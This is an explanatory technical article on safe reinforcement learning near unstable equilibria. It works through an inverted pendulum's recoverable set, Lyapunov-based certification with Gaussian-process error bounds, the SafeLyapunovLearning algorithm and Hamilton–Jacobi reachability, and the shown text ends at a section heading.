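# Safe learning near unstable equilibria: safe-set expansion, recoverability and data, with the inverted pendulum as test case

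## Why is an upright pendulum hard to learn about safely?

In control engineering, safe learning means having a machine improve from its own trials without any trial ending in failure. This is hardest near an unstable equilibrium, a state where a system can rest but any small deviation grows unless corrected. The textbook example is a pole standing on its end. Rockets under thrust, some fighter aircraft, quadrotors and legged robots pose the same problem, and their failures are more expensive.

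Engineers call the pole an inverted pendulum and have tested control methods on it since the 1950s. It has one moving part, two numbers describe its state, and failure is obvious. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) uses a simulated pendulum to test an algorithm that starts from a small safe region and enlarges it with data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses one for the same purpose. The worked example here takes its mass, length and friction from the 2016 paper.

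### One equation, two resting positions

Write θ for the angle of the pole from upright in radians, θ' for its angular speed and θ'' for its angular acceleration. A motor at the pivot applies a torque u. For a mass m at the end of a light rod of length l, the motion obeys

ml²θ'' = mgl sin θ − μθ' + u

The left side is the pole's inertia times its acceleration. On the right, mgl sin θ is the torque from gravity, with g = 9.81 m/s², μθ' is friction, which always opposes the motion, and u is the torque from the motor. The sign of the gravity term causes most of the difficulty. When the pole leans to the right, gravity turns it further to the right, and this torque increases with the lean up to 90 degrees.

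With the motor off, the pole can rest only straight up or straight down, where sin θ is zero and gravity exerts no torque. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium as open-loop stable (stable without any control) if motions that start close enough to it stay close, and unstable if they diverge. By this definition, the hanging position is stable and the upright one is unstable, because a small push makes the pole fall away from it.

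Feedback control can still keep the pole up. A controller, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule that chooses the input u from the measured state many times a second. A simple one pushes against both the lean and the speed: u = −k₁θ − k₂θ', with k₁ and k₂ positive. For small leans, the gravity torque in this pendulum is about 0.74θ newton-metres, so any k₁ above 0.74 Nm per radian is enough to turn the pole back towards the vertical. An engineer who knows m, l and μ fairly well and has a strong motor has little left to learn. Learning safely becomes difficult when these values are uncertain and the motor is weak.

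### Learning from trials

A learning controller works in a loop. In each trial, it acts on the pole while sensors record the angle, speed and torque. A program then compares the actual acceleration with the acceleration its model predicted. The model is a formula that gives the next state from the present state and input. The program refits the model to reduce the error, then uses it to compute a new controller for the next trial.

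Most reinforcement-learning algorithms, which improve a policy by trial and error, get their data by trying all sorts of actions, including bad ones. In a video game, a bad action loses a few points. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, where random exploratory actions would almost certainly end in a crash, so the learner has to consider before each experiment whether it could recover afterwards. After computing a policy, the paper's algorithm therefore works out a region from which that policy brings the system back to equilibrium, and takes new measurements only inside that region.

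So safe learning depends on knowing the states from which the pendulum can recover. One can calculate these exactly, or nearly so, once the pendulum's parameters are known. The learner doesn't know those parameters, but the calculation shows the difficulty it faces.

### How fast a deviation grows

The pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues in the 2016 paper has m = 0.15 kg, l = 0.5 m and μ = 0.05 Nms/rad. Dividing the equation by ml² = 0.0375, and replacing sin θ by θ, which is accurate for small angles, gives the linearised equation

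θ'' = 19.62θ − 1.33θ' + 26.7u

The replacement costs little here. At 5 degrees θ exceeds sin θ by about 0.1%, and at 30 degrees by less than 5%.

Angle and speed both change all the time and each affects the other, which makes it awkward to see where the pole is heading. It helps to look for a combination of the two that evolves on its own. Try z = aθ + θ', with a number a still to find. Its rate of change is aθ' + θ'', and substituting the linearised equation turns this into

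z' = (a − 1.33)θ' + 19.62θ + 26.7u

The aim is to have the first two terms equal some constant λ times z, which is λaθ + λθ'. That requires λ = a − 1.33 and λa = 19.62. Together these make a quadratic equation, a² − 1.33a − 19.62 = 0, whose positive solution is a = 5.15, and λ follows as 3.81. The result is

z = 5.15θ + θ' and z' = 3.81z + 26.7u

This z is the unstable coordinate, or unstable mode, and λ = 3.81 per second is its growth rate. With the motor off, z grows like e^(3.81t) and doubles every 0.18 seconds. A pole that starts at rest one degree from vertical passes 30 degrees after about a second.

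The quadratic's other solution, a = −3.81, gives a second combination, θ' − 3.81θ, which shrinks at a rate of 5.15 per second without the motor. Every free motion of the pole mixes a growing part with a shrinking part. If z is exactly zero, only the shrinking part is present. For example, a pole that leans 10 degrees and swings inward at 0.90 rad/s would coast up to the vertical and stop there. But nobody can rely on hitting zero exactly, and any error in z starts doubling at once. To prevent a fall, a controller therefore has to act on z but can ignore the shrinking part.

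Without friction, the growth rate would be the square root of g/l, or 4.43 per second. In *Respect the Unstable*, based on a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) uses this square root to explain why a person can easily balance a broomstick on the hand but cannot balance a pencil. Shorter poles diverge faster, while the person's reaction time stays the same. Stein estimates that balancing gets dramatically harder for people when the pole is shorter than about a foot and a half, so the half-metre pole in the example is close to the human limit. The growth rate of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, reached 6 per second at some speeds, and Stein says flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick.

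### Where the motor runs out of strength

Every motor has a maximum torque, and when the controller commands more, the motor delivers only that maximum, an effect engineers call saturation. In the 2016 experiment, the limit is chosen so that the pole cannot recover from beyond 30 degrees. For a pole at rest, this limit is mgl sin 30° = 0.368 Nm, the torque gravity exerts at 30 degrees. A motor with this limit can hold the pole there but is too weak any further out.

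The equation for z shows what saturation does to a moving pole. Suppose z is positive. The best the motor can do is to push the other way with all it has, u = −0.368, which contributes −26.7 × 0.368 = −9.81 to the rate of change. The instability contributes +3.81z. If 3.81z is the smaller of the two, z shrinks and the pole can come back. If it is the larger, z grows in spite of full torque, and since a larger z grows faster still, waiting makes matters worse. The two cancel at z = 9.81/3.81, so in the linear model the pole is recoverable only if

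|z| < 2.57

Stein generalizes this argument. If a system has an unstable direction and its control is limited, some deviations along that direction are too large for any controller to reverse, so the system can be stable only locally. Stein adds that limits on how *fast* an input can change have the same effect, and mentions the prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter, which crashed on landing in February 1989. According to the media reports Stein cites, the hardware worked, but the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move quickly enough.

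The table below applies the limit to a few pendulum states. Speed is positive when the pole moves away from the vertical.

| Angle | Speed (rad/s) | z | Recoverable in the linear model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.17 | 0.62 | yes |
| 10° | 0 | 0.90 | yes |
| 10° | 1 | 1.90 | yes |
| 10° | 2 | 2.90 | no |
| 0° | 2.4 | 2.40 | yes |
| 35° | 0 | 3.14 | no |
| 40° | −2 | 1.59 | yes |

Angle alone is a poor guide to whether the pole can recover. A pole at 40 degrees swinging back at 2 rad/s can still return to the vertical, but one at 10 degrees swinging outward at the same speed cannot. Even if the motor immediately applies full opposing torque, the second pole slows but passes 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) after about a quarter of a second, still moving outward at nearly 0.9 rad/s. Beyond that angle, the torque from gravity exceeds the motor's maximum, and the pole speeds up again.

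The conclusion doesn't depend on the linear approximation. With sin θ back in the equation, the largest recoverable speed at 10 degrees is about 1.73 rad/s instead of 1.67, so 2 rad/s is still too fast. "Recoverable" here means recoverable without falling. A pole that is free to turn all the way round can fall, hang, and then build up enough swing to get upright again, even with this motor. The calculation counts a fall as failure, as the learning experiments do, because the pendulum stands in for aircraft and rockets, which can't try again after a crash.

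A mobile robot can also look safe when it isn't. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot can be some distance from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it because of its speed or orientation. Its distance from the obstacle, like the pendulum's angle, doesn't by itself show whether it is safe.

### Three sets of states

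"Safe" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about safe exploration comes from treating them as the same. Plotting each state of the pole as a point, with angle on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical, helps distinguish them.

The recoverable set contains all states from which some permitted sequence of inputs brings the system back to the equilibrium. On the map it is a slanted band through the origin, between the lines 5.15θ + θ' = 2.57 and 5.15θ + θ' = −2.57. The band slopes downward from left to right because the pole can recover from a larger lean if it is already moving back. Physics and the motor determine the band, so the learner cannot widen it. In *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues find the same shape for the general case with one growing and one shrinking mode, where the recoverable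 region is bounded only in the unstable coordinate. For a real pole the band cannot extend forever, because the linear equation is inaccurate at large angles. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a numerical method for systems too complicated for such a formula. This method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the maximal safe set, which is closely related to the recoverable set. From any state outside the maximal safe set, no control signal can prevent failure.

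The region of attraction contains all states from which one *particular* controller brings the system back. It lies inside the band by definition and is often much smaller. For example, a crude controller that responds only to the angle, with u = −1.5θ up to the motor's limit, balances the pole well enough near the vertical. If the pole swings through the upright position at 2.4 rad/s, then z = 2.40, and immediate full torque would bring it back. But this controller applies no torque at that moment because the angle is zero. After about two hundredths of a second, z has passed 2.57, and the controller has only begun to push noticeably.

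A better controller can also fail in this way. Favez and colleagues simulate a system in which the unstable coordinate x₁ is recoverable between −1 and 1, with an input limit of 1. The simulation starts at x₁ = −0.8, with the stable coordinate x₂ at 2.8. A standard linear controller, u = −6x₁ − 3x₂, performs well near the origin, but here it responds mostly to the large x₂. It computes an input of −3.6, which the limit cuts to −1, and this pushes x₁ towards the edge instead of back towards zero, so the state escapes. A controller that uses only x₁ recovers from this and every other point in the recoverable region, but it is sluggish near the equilibrium, where it leaves x₂ to decay at its own rate. Favez and colleagues therefore fade out the response to x₂ as x₁ nears its limit, and they prove that the resulting region of attraction fills the whole recoverable set. Using only the unstable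 coordinate also works for the pendulum in the linear model, where u = −Kz recovers the entire band for any K above 0.143. But the controller needs a correct z, and the formula for z contains the friction and the length of the pole.

The certified set contains the states that the learner computes to be safe from its current model and data. Methods like those Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced set its boundary using Lyapunov functions and error bounds from statistical models called Gaussian processes. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function whose steady decrease proves that the system will return to equilibrium. On the map, the certified set might be an ellipse around the origin that grows as data arrive.

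The region of attraction lies inside the band by definition. The ellipse is supposed to lie inside the region of attraction, but this is an empirical claim and can be false. A learner that relies on it takes measurements at the edge of the ellipse, on the assumption that the pendulum will return from there.

The 2016 experiment is a clear case where the claim is false. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave their learner a prior model with the mass 0.05 kg too low and no friction, and designed the controller from that model. The region that looked safe on the prior model alone was larger than the true region of attraction, so it included states from which the pole falls. Repeating the last section's calculation with the wrong numbers shows how such an error arises. With m = 0.10 kg, the motor seems 50% stronger than it is. The unstable coordinate becomes 4.43θ + θ' and its limit becomes 3.32. For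 the pole at 10 degrees and 2 rad/s, this coordinate is 2.77, which is below the limit, so a learner with a mass error of 50 grams would accept an experiment from which the pole cannot be recovered.

Underestimating the mass also makes the controller worse. In the 2017 paper, the prior model again has too little mass and no friction. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the policy that is optimal for this model applies too little torque to the real pendulum, so its region of attraction is small. The same error therefore makes the set of states that seem safe larger while shrinking the set that is actually safe.

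### Data where a mistake is final

A learner most needs data where its model is least accurate. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that most models are accurate near the point they were built for and get worse further away, which is why their first policy is safe to use only in a small region. Measurements near the vertical improve the model there, but to extend the certified set, the learner has to find out how the pole behaves close to the set's edge. With more data, that edge moves towards the states from which the pole can no longer recover. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026), which trains a neural network to certify the region of attraction of a torque-limited pendulum, finds the edge of that region especially difficult, because states on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together and a small error turns recovery into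 failure.

An experiment also has to vary the input to measure its effect, and near the vertical this quickly uses up the safety margin. A pole at 10 degrees moving outward at 1 rad/s is recoverable, with z = 1.90, but z passes 2.57 if the motor pauses for 0.08 seconds or applies full torque in the wrong direction for 0.04 seconds. A controller testing an unusual torque has about that long to detect the effect and change the torque.

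Small prediction errors do not guarantee that a learned controller will keep the pendulum upright. Toso and colleagues study systems that learn a compressed description of the state from camera images, train it to predict its own next value, and then base a controller on it. They prove that a controller can stabilise a linear system from such a description if and only if the description preserves every mode that does not decay by itself. They also construct linear systems for which a standard training objective reaches its minimum while the description omits all the unstable modes. The remaining modes decay and are perfectly predictable, so the training error does not reveal the omission. In their simulation of a linearised cart-pole, a pole hinged to a motor-driven cart, a controller trained with that objective failed to stabilise the system. The construction is a worst case and gives little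 indication of how often this happens in practice. For the pendulum, it means that a model should be judged by its error in z, which determines whether the pole stays up, rather than by its average error over all recorded states.

Hardware tests give some idea of how much a seemingly minor simplification can hurt a controller. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one controller on a linear cart-pole model that neglects friction and another on a detailed model of their laboratory apparatus. In simulation, the first controller balanced the pole on both models, with little visible difference. On the real apparatus, it failed in three of five runs, and in the other two the cart shook back and forth without settling. Xu and Tran then simulated about 81,000 starting states. The first controller recovered from 33% of them on the linear model and 20% on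 the detailed one. The second recovered from 57% on the detailed model. Many of the states were chosen close to earlier successes, so the percentages are useful for comparing controllers but do not measure the size of any region. The drop from 33% to 20% matters to a learner because it reflects states that the learner's own model counts as recoverable but the machine does not return from.

None of this would be much of a problem near the hanging position. For small angles φ from that position, the same pendulum obeys φ'' = −19.62φ − 1.33φ' + 26.7u, with the sign of the gravity term reversed. If the motor applies full torque in one direction indefinitely, the pole comes to rest 30 degrees to one side. When the motor turns off, the pole swings back and forth, and the swings halve in size about every second. The learner can make any number of these mistakes, wait a few seconds after each and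 start again with all the data it has collected.

For an ideal pendulum, it is sensible to take measurements while the pole hangs down. The numbers 19.62, 1.33 and 26.7 are the same in both positions, so these measurements also determine the upright equation. This works because the form of the equation is already known and only three numbers are missing. The learning methods are meant for systems where the form itself is in doubt, such as an aircraft whose aerodynamics change with its attitude or a robot with flexible joints and an imperfectly understood motor. For these systems, data from one region are of little use for predicting behaviour in another, so the learner has to measure near the unstable equilibrium itself.

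The learner can start with some knowledge, however. In the 2016 experiment, it has a controller that works close to the vertical and a small region it may assume is safe: angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second. At the worst corner of that region, z is 0.62, about a quarter of the way to the limit. From there, the motor could be off for 0.37 seconds and the pole would still be recoverable, provided the motor then applied the right torque.

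## How does a learner certify a safe region and enlarge it?

Outside its small starting region, the learner has no proof that the pole will return upright. Testing new states there is unsafe because the pole might fall. The learner has to use measurements from inside the region to predict what would happen just outside, and allow for errors in its model. The 2016 algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues does this for a fixed controller, and their 2017 algorithm does it for one that improves as data arrive.

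### Proving a return one step at a time

Let x stand for the state of the pole (its angle and speed), π(x) for the torque the controller chooses in that state, and f(x, u) for the state one time step (say, a hundredth of a second) after the motor applies torque u. With a Lyapunov function, the learner can show that the pole returns from x using only single-step predictions. Simulating the whole motion would chain together many predictions, and while the motor is at its limit, any error in the predicted z doubles every 0.18 seconds.

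Such a function v assigns each state a number, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Suppose that for some c the condition

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

holds at every state with v(x) ≤ c, apart from the equilibrium itself. Then the pole returns from all of these states. If v is at most c now, it is below c one step later, so the state is still in the level set, the condition applies again, and the pole can never get out. Meanwhile v keeps falling. It cannot level off at some positive value, because on the part of the level set where v is at or above that value, the drop per step has a smallest size greater than zero (as long as v and f are continuous and the level set is bounded). Enough drops of that size would carry v below the supposed floor. So v tends to zero, and the state tends to the only place where v is zero.

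The condition has to hold throughout the level set, because a decrease in v at one state is not enough if v increases at the next.

Finding a suitable v is often difficult. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the total energy as a good candidate for mechanical systems. In the 2016 experiment they used a quadratic function, whose level sets are ellipses, obtained from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. In 2017 they took v(x) to be the total future cost of running the controller from x, where each step has a positive cost r unless the pole is at rest upright. The cost from x is the cost of the present step plus the cost from the next state, so v falls by exactly r at each step. This argument requires an undiscounted sum, but the 2017 algorithm discounts later costs, so its v is only a candidate until a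 separate check confirms the decrease.

The pendulum's unstable coordinate z gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. Take v = z² and the controller u = −0.5z, up to the motor's limit of 0.368 Nm. At z = 2 the motor pushes back with full torque, so z changes at a rate of 3.81 × 2 − 9.81 = −2.19 per second. A hundredth of a second later z is 1.978, and v has dropped from 4 to 3.913. At z = 2.5 the drop is much smaller, from 6.25 to 6.236, and beyond 2.57 v rises. The condition therefore holds on every level set inside the recoverable band. (The shrinking part of the motion, as before, takes care of itself.)

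Unless the learner knows the growth rate and the effect of the torque exactly, it also needs to know how wrong its prediction of the next state might be.

### A model with error bounds

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into two parts, f = h + g, where h is the engineer's prior model and g is its error. Each measurement gives one noisy value of g, the difference between the measured state and the state h predicts. A Gaussian process uses these values to estimate g at every other pair of state and torque. It relies mainly on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that sets how similar the errors at two such pairs, a and b, should be. For many kernels, k(a, b) is high when a and b are similar and close to zero when they are far apart.

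Suppose the learner has measured at a₁, …, aₙ and found errors y₁, …, yₙ. For a new pair a, the model's prediction of the next state and the variance of that prediction are

μ(a) = h(a) + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here k is the list of kernel values between a and each measured pair, K is the table of kernel values among the measured pairs, s² is the variance of the sensor noise, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of observed errors. The symbol μ denotes the prediction, not the friction coefficient. The formulas apply to one component of the state at a time. The prediction is the engineer's model plus a weighted sum of the observed errors, with most of the weight usually on errors measured at pairs similar to a.

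A single measurement reduces the model's uncertainty mainly at nearby pairs. Let k(a, a) be 1 and the noise variance 0.01. For a pair whose kernel value with the measured pair is 0.9, σ² is 1 − 0.81/1.01 = 0.20, so σ falls from 1 to 0.45. For a more distant pair, with a kernel value of 0.5, σ falls only to 0.87.

The formula for σ² uses the locations of the learner's measurements but not the measured values y, so a surprising result does not widen the error bounds unless the program also refits the kernel. How far one can trust σ therefore depends heavily on the choice of kernel.

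To turn σ into a bound, Berkenkamp and colleagues require a calibrated model, one for which

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u)

holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all states, all torques and all stages of learning at once. For the pendulum, the left side adds up the errors in angle and speed, and σ adds up the two standard deviations. They show that a Gaussian process satisfies this if

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

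Here s is a bound on the noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements taken so far could have given about g. For common kernels γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements, so σ can shrink faster than β grows. B is an upper bound on the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is large for functions that are large or vary sharply. The engineer has to supply B, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a sharp change between the measured points.

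The last ingredient is the Lipschitz constant L_v, the most that v can change per unit of distance. If the true next state lies within βσ of the predicted one, the next value of v is at most

v⁺(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u)

In the example with v = z², L_v is 5.15 inside the recoverable band. If the model's prediction is correct and its error bound is 0.01, the upper bound on v⁺ at z = 2 is 3.913 + 0.051 = 3.964. This is below the current value of 4, so the learner can rely on a decrease. With an error bound of 0.02, the upper bound on v⁺ rises to 4.016 and the learner can't rely on a decrease, although z would in fact shrink. The model has to be more accurate as the pole gets closer to the limit of recovery, and at z = 2.5 the error bound has to be below 0.003.

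### Checking infinitely many states with a grid

A level set contains infinitely many states, and a computer can check only finitely many. The algorithm therefore covers the state space with a grid so fine that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. Between a state and its nearest grid point, the change in v over one step can differ by at most Lτ, where

L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

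combines the Lipschitz constants of v, of the dynamics and of the controller. If v⁺(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ at every grid point in the level set, then v also decreases at all the states in between. The formula penalises jerky controllers. If the torque changes abruptly from one state to the next, L_π is large, and the grid has to be finer to compensate.

In the example L is about 13.2, so a grid with τ = 0.001 requires v to drop by an extra 0.013 per step. No function can meet a fixed margin very close to the equilibrium, where v is almost zero, so the learner has to treat the initial region as safe without this check. In the 2016 experiment, that region covered values of z up to 0.62. The table uses the same region and shows how far the certified set extends for different error bounds, if the model's predictions are correct and the bound is the same everywhere.

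| Error bound βσ on the next z | Largest certified z |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.62 (no growth) |
| 0.01 | 2.18 |
| 0.005 | 2.36 |
| 0.0025 | 2.43 |
| 0 | 2.50 |

With an error bound of 0.02, the check fails just outside the initial region, where v is small and decreases only slightly at each step. Halving the bound lets the check pass there, and the set grows almost to the limit. Further halvings add less each time. The grid leaves the strip between 2.50 and 2.57 uncertified even with a perfect model. With a real Gaussian process, the set grows more gradually because the error bounds are wider away from the data.

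The 2016 experiment shows the same effect of the grid. After 100 measurements, the certified ellipse was still smaller than the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute this to the margin Lτ and note that a finer grid would enlarge the ellipse. But fine grids require a lot of computation. In the example, τ = 0.001 takes about 2,600 points for z alone and over six million for two coordinates at the same spacing, and each further coordinate multiplies the number by about 2,600. The check does not have to run in real time, because the pole can stay under the last certified controller while the computer runs it.

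### The algorithm step by step

The practical algorithm in the 2017 paper is called SafeLyapunovLearning. It begins with the initial controller and the Gaussian process and repeats five steps.

1. **Update the controller.** The controller is a neural network. The program adjusts its weights by gradient descent to lower the predicted long-run cost over the grid. It adds v⁺(x, π(x)) − v(x) + Lτ to the cost at each grid point, which favours controllers that pass the decrease check with room to spare.
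2. **Find the largest certified level set.** With the new controller held fixed, the program looks for the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes the check.
3. **List the permitted experiments.** For each state in this level set and each torque from a list of candidates, the program computes v⁺(x, u). It keeps the pairs for which v⁺ is at most c.
4. **Measure where the model is least certain.** Among these pairs, the program picks the one with the widest range of possible values for the next v. The controller steers the pole to that state, and the motor applies the chosen torque.
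5. **Refit the model.** The program adds the measurement to the Gaussian process and starts again.

The experiments in step 3 have to meet a weaker condition than the controller does. Under the controller v must fall, but during an experiment it may rise, as long as the next state is still inside the level set. For example, in the table row with an error bound of 0.01, the certified set extends to z = 2.18. At z = 1.9 the learner may apply full torque in the wrong direction for one step, which takes z to about 2.07. At z = 2 the same torque would take z to 2.17, where the model's error could put it outside the set, so the learner has to choose a milder torque. These experiments let the learner gather data about torques its controller would never choose. After each experiment, the controller serves as the backup controller and brings the pole back.

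The region grows because better data lower σ, which lowers v⁺ and allows more grid points to pass the check. Since the kernel links neighbouring states, a measurement just inside the edge also reduces the uncertainty just outside it. Growth is slower if the learner relies on Lipschitz constants alone, because it must assume the dynamics change as fast as those constants allow.

Step 1 can fail, and the new controller may have a smaller certified region than the old one. This slows learning but doesn't make it unsafe, because the learner measures only inside the region certified for its current controller and can always go back to the previous one. Berkenkamp and colleagues also reduce the time that steps 3 and 4 take. The program can sample pairs at random within the level set instead of listing them all. It can also consider only torques close to the one the controller would apply, since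 data about very different torques seldom help to expand the region.

### What the 2017 theorem guarantees

For an idealised version of this algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ throughout learning (their Theorem 4). The certified set always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current controller, and no experiment takes the system out of that region. After a finite number of measurements, the learner also knows at least as many safe experiments as a hypothetical learner that starts from the same initial region, obeys the same safety rule and can learn the next value of v at any permitted pair to within an error ε.

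The proof needs several assumptions:

- The learner has an initial controller that stabilises the system in some small region.
- The dynamics and the controllers are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
- The model error g has an RKHS norm below the known limit B, and the noise is bounded or has similarly thin tails.
- Someone supplies the Lyapunov function.
- The sensors measure the full state, and the learner can reach every state in the certified set.

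Reaching every state can be hard because the controller has to get there without leaving the certified set. To reach 10 degrees and 1 rad/s, for example, it has to move the pole through that angle at that speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the learner choose only among states it can reach safely, and they acknowledged in 2017 that unreachable states limit any safe exploration in practice.

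The number of measurements in the theorem is finite but can be enormous. It increases with the number of state-action pairs on the grid, and halving ε at least quadruples it. The theorem proves that exploration will eventually be complete, but it is little help in planning an experiment.

The idealised algorithm also differs from SafeLyapunovLearning in three ways. It uses the Lipschitz constants to extend the safe set outward from known safe pairs. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a pair once judged safe remains safe. In each round, it finds the controller with the largest possible certified region, a problem that Berkenkamp and colleagues call intractable in general.

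### The pendulum experiment

They tested the practical version on the simulated pendulum whose prior model has too little mass and no friction. The learned controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The algorithm started from the small region of attraction of the controller designed for the prior model. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the new controller's true region of attraction. The new controller also brought the pole upright much more effectively than the initial one, and the pole never fell during learning.

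Berkenkamp and colleagues used a simulation, so they could compute the true region of attraction and confirm that the certified set was inside it. On a real machine, this check would require trying states from which the machine might not recover. But the test was fairly easy, because they chose the kernel to capture errors from wrong parameters and numerical integration, which were the errors in the simulation.

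The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the practical version departs from it in several ways. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical error bounds too conservative and fixed the multiplier β at 2. The bound then holds with high probability at each state separately (about 95% if the errors are Gaussian), but not at every state simultaneously. Theoretical formulas can give far larger multipliers. For 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, the formula in the 2016 paper gives more than 360, even with γ as low as 1. The experiment in that paper also used 2. Error bounds 180 times as wide would have kept the certified set from growing at all.

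The practical version also replaces the global Lipschitz constant of v with local ones. In the example with v = z², the global constant is 5.15, but near z = 0.1 the function changes at a rate of only about 0.2, so the check there can be much less strict. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the safety guarantee. However, the practical version no longer guarantees full exploration. Gradient descent may settle on a mediocre controller, and the region may stop growing long before it reaches its limit.

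### Fitting the Lyapunov function to the region

Even with full exploration, the learner finds only the largest region it can certify *with the given v*, which can be small. The level sets of a quadratic v are ellipses, which fit badly into a slanted band because they touch its edges at isolated points and leave out long stretches of safe states on either side. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) call this a shape mismatch and train a neural network to provide v instead.

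Their function is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of the network's output φ(x). It is never negative, and they build the layers so that only a zero input produces a zero output. So v is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights are, and only the decrease condition depends on training. The program finds the largest level set that passes the grid check and samples states from a somewhat larger one. It then simulates the controller from each sampled state for a fixed number of steps. If a run ends inside the certified set, its starting state counts as safe, because the return from there is already proved. The program then reshapes v so that the level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, and repeats the grid check.

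On a simulated pendulum with limited torque and a fixed linear controller, the level set covered most of the true region of attraction after 18 rounds. It was larger than both the ellipse from the linear-quadratic regulator and the level set of a sixth-degree polynomial, which Richards and colleagues computed with sum-of-squares programming. That method needs polynomial dynamics, so it could not account for the torque limit, and the polynomial certified only a small set.

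Training can get stuck without enlarging the set, and the set can even shrink if the decrease condition fails near the equilibrium, where v is almost flat. The grid check still prevents the program from certifying unsafe states, provided the model of the dynamics is correct. It was correct in this experiment because the program simulated the pendulum's true equations. Richards and colleagues propose using the Gaussian process's prediction when the dynamics are unknown, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a flexible v can certify more states, but it doesn't show how well the method works with a wrong model.

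### Treating the model error as an opponent

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is another way to certify a safe region, and it doesn't need a Lyapunov function. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) combined it with a learned Gaussian process model, and *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) developed the approach further. Both papers treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from failure, while an imaginary opponent tries to make the system fail by choosing the model error at every moment, within the bounds of the Gaussian process.

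For the pendulum, suppose failure means leaning more than 30 degrees. Let l(x) be the present distance from failure, which is 20 degrees for a pole at 10 degrees. The quantity of interest is M(x), the smallest distance from failure that the pole will ever have if both sides play as well as they can. In the version that Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describes, a computer starts with M = l on a grid and repeatedly replaces M(x) by

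min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of M(next state) }

where d is the model error. Each round looks one time step further ahead. Take the unrecoverable pole from the earlier example, at 10 degrees and moving outward at 2 rad/s. Its l is a comfortable 20 degrees, but after about 30 rounds with steps of a hundredth of a second, M is negative even if the model has no error at all. The safe set consists of the states where M settles at zero or above.

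In the linear model of the pendulum, the opponent shrinks this set by using the full model error against the motor. If the model may be wrong about the angular acceleration by up to 1 rad/s², the limit on z falls from 2.57 to (9.81 − 1)/3.81 = 2.31. When data reduce the possible error to 0.5 rad/s², the limit rises to 2.44. The set grows as the model improves, as it does with Lyapunov functions.

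This method approximates the recoverable set itself, under the worst error the bounds allow, while a Lyapunov check certifies the region of one particular controller. The calculation also gives the safest action for each state, so nobody has to design a backup controller beforehand. Inside the safe set, the learning algorithm can take any action, and the safe action takes over only at the boundary. However, the certificate proves only that the pole won't fall, not that it will settle upright. Finding M also takes a lot of computation, and Akametalu considers grid methods impractical in general for systems with more than about six state variables. To avoid recomputing the set from scratch on the robot, Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, learn a safe controller in simulation and use it to generate safe sets online, beginning with a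 conservative one.

Both kinds of certificate rely on correct error bounds, a weakness that Fisac and colleagues also address. Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, so the robot always acts on bounds from older data. In their framework, as the robot moves, it therefore uses its latest measurements to recalculate the probability that the true model error at its current state lies within those bounds. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe action takes over at once, even far from the boundary. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller can hold the system inside any contour of M on which the bounds are correct, even if they are wrong elsewhere, so a robot that retreats before it crosses the last such contour remains safe.

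They tested the framework on a quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. It began in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed. This is an easier problem than the pendulum, since in their model a small error in height or speed doesn't grow exponentially by itself. They then switched on a fan whose effect was not in the model. The quadrotor backed away from the disturbed air when it used the online test, but without the test it could hit the ground even while following the computed safe policy.

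## How can the safe region outgrow what the controller can recover from?

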